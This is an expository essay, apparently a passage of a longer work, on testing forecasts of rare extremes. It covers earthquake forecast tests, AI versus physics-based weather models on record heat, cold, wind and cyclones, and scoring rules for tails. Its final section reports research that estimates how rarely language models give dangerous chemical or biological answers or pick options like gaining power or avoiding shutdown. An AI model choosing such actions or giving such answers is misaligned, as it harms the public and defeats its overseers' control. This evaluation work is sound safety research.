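Both sides could test the maps by counting exceedances everywhere, not just after disasters. Stein and colleagues want mapmakers to do this and to compare each map with a simpler one, such as a map that assigns the same hazard to a whole region. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) complain that nobody has validated the method by objective testing. Such a test would be slow, because shaking from one great earthquake can exceed the mapped level at hundreds of sites at once, and those sites count as little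 more than one observation. Governments also revise their maps after surprises, as Japan did after 2011, so a new map starts with almost no record.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

Researchers can test forecasts of smaller earthquakes much faster. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of seismologists, runs prospective tests, in which forecasters fix their predictions before the earthquakes happen. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) explains that these tests use only data gathered after a model enters the experiment. CSEP also keeps the original forecasts so other scientists can repeat the evaluation.

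In California, a forecaster divides the region into cells of 0.1 degrees on each side and states how many earthquakes of each magnitude to expect in each cell. Some tests check whether the totals, locations and magnitudes are consistent with what happened. If a model expects 10 earthquakes and their number follows a Poisson distribution, for instance, it passes with any number from 4 to 17. Other tests compare models using a likelihood score. If a model expects λ earthquakes in a cell and n occur, the score is

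n ln λ − λ − ln n!

and the model with the higher total is better. Suppose two models expect the same number of earthquakes overall, but one gave twice the rate to every cell where an earthquake happened. It gains ln 2, or about 0.69, for each earthquake. That gain is the same for a magnitude-4 earthquake as for a magnitude-9 one, which releases 32 million times as much energy.

Prospective tests can overturn results from old data. Several long-term models for California had looked better than a simple benchmark on past earthquakes. When CSEP tested them on the 40 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more between 2011 and 2020, none was significantly better.

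The largest test so far covers next-day forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, evaluated more than 50,000 forecasts from 27 models against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between 2007 and 2018. Some of the models were consistent with the observed earthquakes. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, which reported earlier results from the same programme, found that most models predicted too many earthquakes but got their locations about right.

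The amount of evidence falls quickly as magnitude increases. In the supplement by Bayona and colleagues, the comparisons for magnitude 4.95 and above rest on 7 earthquakes in one period and 6 in another. The largest earthquake in the region during the test had a magnitude of 7.2. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, 597 earthquakes in 11 years imply one of about magnitude 8 every 190 years, so an 11-year test is unlikely to include one.

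Giving large earthquakes more weight doesn't solve the problem. A report for the Statewide California Earthquake Center, *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025), tests a score based on the largest 5% of earthquakes. The score divides the average rate a model forecast at the times and places of those earthquakes by its average rate everywhere. This prevents a forecaster from improving the score by always predicting disaster, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. But the score's variance is "extremely high relative to its mean." The STEP model came second in 2014, when only three earthquakes were in the top 5%, and last in 2017. The report also concludes that CSEP's models are too similar, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent models.

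*Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues) found that the best long-term models used more than a century of earthquakes together with information about faults. The models' rankings were stable over the ten years, though no model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space. These results are evidence that knowledge of faults improves forecasts at magnitudes that occur often enough to test in a decade. California's official long-term forecast relies on faults even more heavily for its largest earthquakes, about which CSEP's tests have provided little evidence.

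### Neural networks and aftershocks

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and her colleagues trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would happen, using more than 131,000 pairs of main shocks and aftershocks. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a standard calculation based on stress in the rock. The next year Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched that performance with a logistic regression that had two adjustable parameters, while the network had 13,451. The network's test score was real, but the standard calculation was a weak baseline, and the score was not evidence that the network had learned anything complicated.

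A harder rival for forecasts of when earthquakes will happen is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model (ETAS), which government agencies in several countries use. In ETAS, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ k(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum covers every past earthquake. Each one raises the rate by an amount k that grows exponentially with its magnitude mᵢ, and g makes the effect fade with time. A seismologist can read off why the forecast is high on a given day.

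*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) compared ETAS with five neural models on Californian data, and none beat it. The neural models came closest in quiet periods and did worst during large earthquake sequences. Two of them could produce full daily forecasts. Across California, the observed number of earthquakes was consistent with ETAS on 95.8% of days and with the two neural models on 86% to 87%. On a catalogue of much smaller earthquakes near the San Jacinto fault, the number was consistent with ETAS on 88% of days, with one neural model on 69% and with the other on 0.5%.

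Part of the reason is that the networks received no information about magnitudes, while ETAS did, so the comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks in general. But every model, including ETAS, had trouble with the busiest days, and all those tested on the magnitude-7.2 earthquake of 2010 at first predicted too few aftershocks.

Stockman and colleagues also criticise the test that machine-learning researchers used. Its data came from Japan between 1990 and 2020, but its designers removed November 2010 to December 2011, which includes the Tohoku earthquake, because the sequences in that period were "too long" and "outliers." They also alternated training and test periods, so a network could learn from an earthquake's aftershocks before being tested on predicting that earthquake. A good score was therefore no evidence of how well a model could predict the earthquakes that matter most.

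Even a fair test can depend on a few observations. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Alim (2026) re-examined his own network, which forecasts weekly earthquake counts in the mountains of Central Asia. When he compared it with a linear model that allowed each area its own average rate, its advantage shrank to 3.4%, which was not significant. That gain came from one area in one week, out of 4,420 such cases. Without that case, the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model.

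Alim's other result concerns busy weeks, when an area has three or more earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5. Under his version of ETAS, the expected number of such weeks during the test was 0.72, but six occurred. Adding one parameter that allowed for more variation raised the expected number to 4.45. Most models with that parameter passed a blind test on data from 2024 to September 2026, while those without it failed. The improvement came from a better assumption about the tail, which a simple model could use just as well as a network could.

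Networks may do better when they build on ETAS. *Forecasting the 2016-2017 Central Apennines Earthquake Sequence with a Neural Point Process* (2023) tested a network on earthquakes in central Italy. The network did about as well as ETAS when the data included only earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, and better when the data also included smaller ones. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a network quantities calculated from ETAS and the Gutenberg–Richter law. When this network could also learn from earthquakes below magnitude 3, it forecast the timing of those of magnitude 3 or more in the Italian sequence better than either ETAS or a purely neural model. It did the same on five Californian catalogues.

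But once an earthquake begins, the network forecasts its magnitude only about as well as the Gutenberg–Richter law does. To compare the models, Xiong and colleagues also had to choose a maximum magnitude, which they set at 8.0. However well the network forecasts timing, its record can't show how it would handle an earthquake as large as Tohoku's.

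## AI weather models and record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters find out within days how good a forecast was, so weather models build up track records much faster than models of great earthquakes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses less than a year of forecasts, yet checks each model about 20 million times for each combination of variable and number of days ahead. Models that learn from past weather often get better average scores on records this large than models built on physics. Researchers disagree about whether the learned models also do better when the weather is more extreme than anything in their training data. Much of the disagreement is about how to score forecasts of rare events.

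### Equations and networks

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current weather and uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate what happens next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the best-known one. Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, divides the atmosphere into 137 layers and each layer into cells about 9 km wide. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent their combined effect with approximate formulas.

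A learned model uses a neural network instead of the equations. Its developers train it on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. The model then feeds each prediction back in as the next input until the forecast covers ten days or more. Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses six-hour steps, while Huawei's Pangu-Weather combines networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Microsoft trained Aurora on a wider mix of weather and climate data. Once trained, such a model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas HRES needs a supercomputer.

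GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and HRES are deterministic, meaning each gives one value for each place and time. Google's WeatherNext 2 is probabilistic and produces an ensemble, a set of different forecasts called members, whose spread represents the uncertainty. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 members by starting its physics-based model from slightly different estimates of the current weather.

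The learned models depend on physics indirectly. Most of their training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an older version of ECMWF's model, and most of the learned models start each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of current conditions. But nothing in GraphCast or Pangu-Weather makes their forecasts conserve energy or obey any other physical law. Forecasters can therefore justify relying on HRES by appealing to theory, as users of other simulations do, but to justify relying on GraphCast they have mostly its track record.

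That record is good on average. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a Chinese model called FuXi on weather over land in 2020. GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three models had smaller wind errors at nearly every lead time.

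### Training without the strongest cyclones

In an experiment published in 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, with different training data. One version had all the data, and another had none of the periods with tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then tested the versions on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind.

All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained only on weaker storms could not forecast Category 5 cyclones accurately. No one would have noticed this from an average score, because strong cyclones cover too little of the globe to affect the average. But when the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

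The experiment shows that a learned model can fail in this way, though it was a severe test of a fairly early model. Developers would not normally leave every storm above Category 2 out of the training data, so a working model doesn't have to extrapolate as far.

### The records of 2020

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in ordinary forecasts. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

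On those records, however, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The pattern was the same in 2018. The AI models predicted too few records, and their underestimates grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record exceeded the old one. Errors would grow this way if the forecasts levelled off near the old record, much as the claims manager's fire model might level off at $30 million.

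*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, offers an explanation. The networks essentially interpolate between weather patterns from their training period, whereas physical equations also apply to temperatures that nobody has recorded. The paper also predicts that probabilistic AI models will probably have the same difficulty.

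### The forecaster's dilemma

Critics objected to scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken. Suppose a city's record high is 38°C and, on each of many days, the best available information gives a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 30°C, for an average of 33°C. The table compares three ways of forecasting those days.

| Forecast | Average squared error on record days | Average squared error on all days |
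|---|---|---|
| Always 33°C, the average | 49 | 21 |
| Always 40°C | 0 | 70 |
| 40°C on a random 30% of days, otherwise 30°C | 70 | 42 |

A forecaster who predicts a record every day is right on every record day but is the worst of the three overall. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma, which Sebastian Lerch and his colleagues named in 2017.

The table also shows why deterministic AI models predict so few records. Developers usually train them to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. On these days, a perfectly trained model would always forecast 33°C and never a record, even though it had learned that the chance of one was 30%.

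This argument is a weaker explanation of why HRES did better on record days. A single run of a good physics-based model gives one possible course of the weather, so it should resemble the third forecast, which does worse than the average even on record days. HRES must have had some other advantage. It might forecast extremes too often or have information that the AI models lack, or the AI forecasts might fall short of even the correct average, as Zhang and colleagues suspect.

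The researchers knew about the dilemma and ran other tests. In one, they looked at cases where a model had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES again had smaller errors. In another, they varied how high a forecast had to be before it counted as a warning. For any given share of records caught, HRES raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast. A model can't do better on either test by constantly forecasting records, so the evidence for HRES doesn't come only from days when records occurred.

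### Three scores, three rankings

In October 2026 Zhang joined some of the critics in a study that scored the same forecasts in several ways. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, using forecasts up to ten days ahead from 708 starting times in 2022. The study counted a miss when a record was broken in a grid cell and the model hadn't forecast one. The false-alarm figures are the share of the records a model forecast that did not happen.

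| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Cold: missed | Cold: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, and Aurora had the smallest share of false alarms. HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, which helps explain its small errors on days with record heat. But it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so overforecasting can't fully explain its small errors on those record days.

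The ranking depended on how each score treats the two kinds of mistake. When Biegert and colleagues used squared error on record days alone, HRES was generally best. They then used a weighted squared error over all days, counting only the part of each error beyond the record. At longer lead times, HRES was considerably worse than every AI model on this score, and Aurora was generally best.

The weighted score is itself biased because it penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. If the record is 38°C, a forecast of 37°C on a day that reaches 39°C gets a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 39°C on a day that reaches 37°C gets a penalty of 3. Ordinary squared error would be 4 in both cases. False alarms made up 65% to 86% of HRES's total penalty, so this bias was bound to worsen its score.

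The third score converts each model's forecasts into probabilities based on what happened after forecasts of each size. This removes any consistent bias toward high or low forecasts, so the score measures only the information they contain. HRES was no longer consistently ahead, and Aurora and GraphCast did better on record cold at medium to long lead times. A separate analysis of the weighted score suggested that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. The models differed mainly in how often they forecast a record based on that information.

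Which model is better therefore depends on the user. For every 100 heat records, HRES missed about 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. A health service that uses the forecasts without adjusting them is better off with HRES if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Alternatively, it could use Aurora and also warn when the forecast temperature is slightly below the record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms.

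The conversion into probabilities uses the outcomes of the same forecasts it then scores, which a forecaster can't do before a heatwave. The June 2026 study by Biegert and colleagues used the same method on forecasts from 2020 and found that GraphCast and FuXi had the most information about extremes in most settings. This is stronger evidence of what a forecaster might extract from the models than of the warnings she would actually have given.

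### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

A probabilistic model can give a record a 30% chance without having to forecast that it will happen. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison covers forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

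They used the Brier score, among others, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if it isn't). Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If the true chance is 10%, always forecasting 10% gives an average score of 0.09, while always forecasting 100% gives 0.90.

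In three-day forecasts of record heat, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Both models scored better than the ensemble in every region and at every lead time. At least for heat, this contradicts the prediction that probabilistic AI models would do worse on records.

In the study, 39% to 45% of the heat records that occurred were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The forecaster's dilemma applies here too, because the comparison covers only record days, and an ensemble with an absurdly wide spread would never miss. The Brier scores are better evidence because they cover all days.

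A simple correction closed most of this gap. Weather services routinely adjust a physics-based ensemble using its past errors, and Wessel and colleagues did so with forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They shifted the forecasts and changed their spread to fit a bell curve. Only 9% to 16% of records then exceeded every member, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. But the correction improved the Brier score by only 14%, partly because the corrected ensemble gave too much probability to records.

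The forecasts for 19 July 2022, when London broke its temperature record, illustrate the original problem. As the day approached, the physics-based ensemble's forecasts converged on temperatures that were too low. Twelve hours ahead, every member forecast a temperature below the one that occurred, while WeatherGen still gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to it. The AI models weren't always better that day, since their early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

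### Who decides what the weather was?

Most of the world's grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions of the weather, and these differ on extremes. For 2022, ECMWF's estimates of current weather contained 795,818 cases of record heat over land and the ERA5 reconstruction contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

For their main results, Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ECMWF's estimates, which the developers of both AI models had used in the last stage of training. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the standard instead, most of the AI models' lead disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight Greenwich time. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst when scored against ECMWF's estimates.

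Weather stations offer a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for record heat were 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. Every ensemble missed at least half of the stations' records entirely, with the AI ensembles missing 50% to 52% and the physics-based one 62% to 63%. These results support the claim that the AI models are better at forecasting record heat, but the advantage is much smaller than in the less independent check, where the figures were 9% to 17% against 39% to 45%.

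The number of records also exaggerates how much evidence there is, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells for days.

### What a proper score cannot detect

Proper scoring rules remove the reward for constant alarm, but they barely penalise a forecaster who ignores very rare events. Suppose one fire in 5,000 costs more than $30 million and the manager's model assigns such fires zero probability. Its average Brier score for that event is only 0.00000004 (1/5,000 squared) worse than that of a model with the correct probability, which is too small a difference to detect in any realistic record.

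Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a general result of this kind. For any proper scoring rule with finite average scores, if some distribution has a fatter tail than the true one, there are forecasts whose tails are also too fat but whose average scores are as close as we like to the best possible. Write S(F, G) for the average penalty when someone forecasts F and the outcomes come from G. The proof is close to the mixture argument:

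1. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a fatter tail. Form a mixture M by taking outcomes from H with a small probability λ and from G otherwise.
2. However small λ is, M has as fat a tail as H, because nearly all of its very largest outcomes come from H.
3. If the outcomes came from M, then M would be the best forecast. So anything M loses to G on the outcomes from G, it must win back on the outcomes from H.
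4. On outcomes from H, no forecast beats H itself. M can therefore win at most C = S(G, H) − S(H, H) on each of them, and they make up only a share λ of the total.
5. It follows that S(M, G) − S(G, G) is at most λC/(1 − λ), which shrinks to zero as λ does.

The same steps apply in the more dangerous direction, where the outcomes come from M and a forecaster reports G, leaving out the fat tail. Her average score is then worse by at most λC.

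Asking forecasters for the tail exponent alone doesn't help. Suppose most losses have a tail exponent of 3 and a small share have an exponent of 1.2. The combined distribution has an exponent of 1.2, however small that share is. To score forecasters correctly, the average penalty would have to be lower for 3 when the share is zero and lower for 1.2 as soon as the share is any larger. But average penalties change gradually with the share, so a tiny share can't make 1.2 score better than 3. Expected shortfall can be scored together with VaR, but Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, the tail exponent can't be scored together with any finite set of other quantities.

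The theorem doesn't invalidate the results on record heat. Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts at fixed thresholds that the weather crossed many times a year, and a proper score can rank forecasts at such thresholds. But it can't show that the best-scoring forecast is also right about temperatures far above them.

### Checking the tail directly

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the tails of forecasts separately, by checking whether the forecasts correctly predict how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and by how much.

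The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. If the forecasts are right, it is close to 1. For record heat three days ahead, Wessel and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.97 for WeatherNext 2. The ratio for the physics-based ensemble was 1.48, so records were about 50% more common than forecast. After the bell-curve correction, the ratio was 0.72, so records were less common than forecast.

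To check by how much, they calculate for each outcome Y above the threshold

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than x. Z measures how far up the forecast's own tail the outcome landed. If the tail has the right shape, the values of Z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the outcomes are more extreme than the forecasts allowed.

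Choosing a forecasting method by its average score can favor one that is less reliable in heavy rain. Allen and colleagues corrected ECMWF's next-day rain forecasts at 112 European stations in two ways, one using a thin-tailed distribution and the other a distribution from extreme value theory. The thin-tailed forecasts scored about 1% better on average, but their tails were much too thin at 10 and 15 mm of rain, while those of the other forecasts were close to correct.

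This is only a partial remedy. The formal definition concerns ever higher thresholds, but a test can only check thresholds for which there are enough data. Only about 400 of the roughly 81,500 forecasts tested were for days with more than 15 mm, and 15 mm in a day is far from a disaster. A forecaster can also pass by issuing the same long-run climate statistics every day, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to evacuate. If two forecasts both fail, the test offers no general way to tell which is better.

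### Is record heat a fat-tailed risk?

The records in these studies are fairly common events. Each month is compared with the same month in the 39 years from 1979 to 2017. In a stable climate, a given month in a new year would have a 1 in 40 chance of beating all 39, so a typical place would set a monthly record about every three years. Global warming makes heat records even more frequent.

Temperatures also have thin tails. Suppose a city's hottest July temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C from year to year. The temperature exceeded once in 400 years is only about 1.7°C higher than the temperature exceeded once in 40 years. If fire losses have a tail exponent of 1.2, a loss that is ten times rarer is nearly seven times larger. A model that forecasts accurately just above the old temperature record has therefore been shown to work across most of the range that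 matters, which would not be true of a model of fire losses.

Even when a distribution has a thin tail, its extremes can surprise people who rely only on past data. In June 2021, Lytton in western Canada reached 49.6°C, compared with the previous national record of 45.0°C. Sjoukje Philip and her colleagues fitted an extreme value distribution to the region's temperatures up to 2020, allowing for global warming, and found that the heatwave exceeded the distribution's upper limit.

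Harm from heat may have a fatter tail than temperature does. A few extra degrees can overload hospitals and the electricity grid at the same time, so deaths may rise much faster than the temperature. The AI models' success with record heat is good evidence of how well they forecast temperature, but little evidence of how well a model would forecast deaths.

### Heavy rain and strong cyclones

Rain is a somewhat better test of fat tails. In 2013 Simon Papalexiou and Demetris Koutsoyiannis studied daily rain at more than 15,000 gauges and found tails that typically resemble a power law with an exponent of around 10. Such a tail is fatter than a bell curve's but far thinner than that of the fire losses.

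The evidence on rain is also weaker. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rain data have large regional biases and depend heavily on resolution. The June study by Biegert and colleagues included it, but averaged it over grid cells up to about 170 km wide, which can nearly erase even a violent cloudburst.

GraphCast's forecast of Dubai's record rainfall in April 2024 is a well-known success. According to Zhang and colleagues, it suggests that a learned model can handle an event that is new to a region if similar weather has happened elsewhere. The same explanation fits FourCastNet's partial success with kinds of cyclone that its training data included only from other oceans. Global training data contains a lot of weather that would break records in any one city, so many of the local records in these studies may be easier to predict. The success in Dubai is therefore little evidence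 of how well a model would predict a storm with no precedent anywhere.

For cyclones, the answer depends on what the model is predicting. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of 41 storms, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. FGN was also better at placing the strongest winds within a storm.

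But FGN and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak, while ECMWF's ensemble was closer to the reference data. The training data is probably part of the cause, since ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. Training both models further on ECMWF's more detailed estimates didn't remove the bias. If damage rises with the cube of wind speed, winds that are 10% too low make the damage estimate 27% too low. A coastguard deciding where to send ships could reasonably prefer FGN, but an insurer estimating losses would need to correct its wind speeds first.

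The score for storm positions also has gaps. It covers only storms that enough members of every ensemble predicted, so it leaves out storms that any one model largely missed. It also leaves out cyclones that a model predicted but that never formed.

### What the physics contributes

The equations in a physics-based model give a reason to rely on it beyond its track record. They don't change above the highest temperature ever measured, so nothing in them makes a forecast level off there. Plate motion gave the same kind of reason to expect a magnitude-9 earthquake off Tohoku.

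A good average record does not show that a learned model has absorbed those equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained a network to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, because tiny errors grow rapidly when a physics-based calculation runs backwards. But the network was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a network that ran forwards.

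The accurate networks also lacked the butterfly effect, in which disturbances too small to measure grow rapidly and limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. When the researchers ran the Pangu-Weather version that uses one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, small disturbances grew much more like they do in a physics-based model, but its useful forecasts extended only 2.0 days ahead instead of 9.3. The researchers argue that a network trained on coarse data learns how small-scale weather affects large-scale weather without reproducing the fast-growing errors of small-scale weather. If so, part of the networks' accuracy comes from departing from the physics. This removes one reason to trust them in conditions absent from their training data, although it isn't a defect in ordinary forecasts.

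AI weather models have still learned some physical relationships. In real cyclones, winds are stronger when the pressure at the centre is lower. After allowing for the models' errors in typical wind speed and pressure, Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast reproduced this relationship.

Physics doesn't guarantee good forecasts of extremes either. ECMWF's ensemble uses the equations of motion, but its spread was still far too narrow. The equations don't provide the exact starting state of the atmosphere, and the approximate formulas for clouds may fail in conditions unlike those modellers tuned them for. Wessel and colleagues corrected the narrow spread using the ensemble's track record, in the form of two years of past errors.

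Physics-based models can also simulate storms and heatwaves that have never happened, and developers could use these to train or test learned models. FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones much better when its training data included some. But developers would need a reason to trust the simulations, as they would with simulated refinery fires.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models side by side. Agreement between an AI model and HRES is stronger evidence for a forecast than agreement among AI models, which tend to make errors on the same events. But if the AI model and HRES start from the same estimate of today's weather, an error in that estimate can make both forecasts wrong.

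## Rare failures of language models

People send billions of queries a day to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of them before release. If a developer tries 10,000 queries and gets no dangerous answers, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the model fails on at most 3 queries in 10,000. At that maximum rate, a billion queries would produce 300,000 dangerous answers. To show with the same confidence that a billion queries would produce no more than one on average, the developer would need three billion tests without a dangerous answer.

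The developer has one advantage over the claims manager, which is that she can see a failure in a test without waiting for an outcome. If she asks a language model how to make a poison gas, a usable answer is itself the failure. The manager can run her model on an invented refinery fire, but she won't learn what the fire would have cost.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. The same query can therefore get 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the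 requests. When it chose words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Each query thus has its own probability of failure, even if it has never failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that no test has produced:

1. Draw a set of test queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
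2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
5. Extend the line to smaller values of S. For a million queries, for example, read off the score that one query in a million reaches, and convert it back to a probability.

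Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The power of ten in those odds has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it falls by a third of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Typical chance of a dangerous answer to the worst one |
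|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A developer who read one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

In extreme value theory, a straight line like this corresponds to an exponential tail, and Jones and colleagues assume the scores have one. They justify the assumption partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, and then check it against data.

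They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment will be dangerous. That chance can be high even when no single query is especially risky. If 100,000 queries each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact, which excludes answers that convey the fact in other ways.

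The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the method used 900 test queries to predict 90,000 later ones. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts outside the factor of ten must therefore have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of these misses must have involved very small probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. However, a developer who expects billions of queries needs to know these small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

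In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. They forecast 75% of the cases in which a later query produced the word more than half the time although no test query had.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown, and varied the background instructions a business might give it. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that how a model chooses between two options may not reflect what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

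These results are good evidence that the method works over the range tested, which was at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think this should work because it takes only a little more extrapolation on the graph. But the claims manager's fitted curve also looked fine on a graph, and the ten highest scores are even less evidence than her 50 largest fires. If the few most dangerous queries work for a different reason from the rest, the test queries may contain no sign of them.

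The forecasts also cover only how often a failure will happen. The developer has to judge separately how much harm it would do, since one answer that helps someone make a working weapon could do more harm than a million insulting ones.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect those answers, and weight each by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the copy. If the copy gives a certain answer once in 100 tries and the original would give it once in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders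 can't use it on most commercial models. It also relies on another model to identify harmful answers, and that model can make mistakes.

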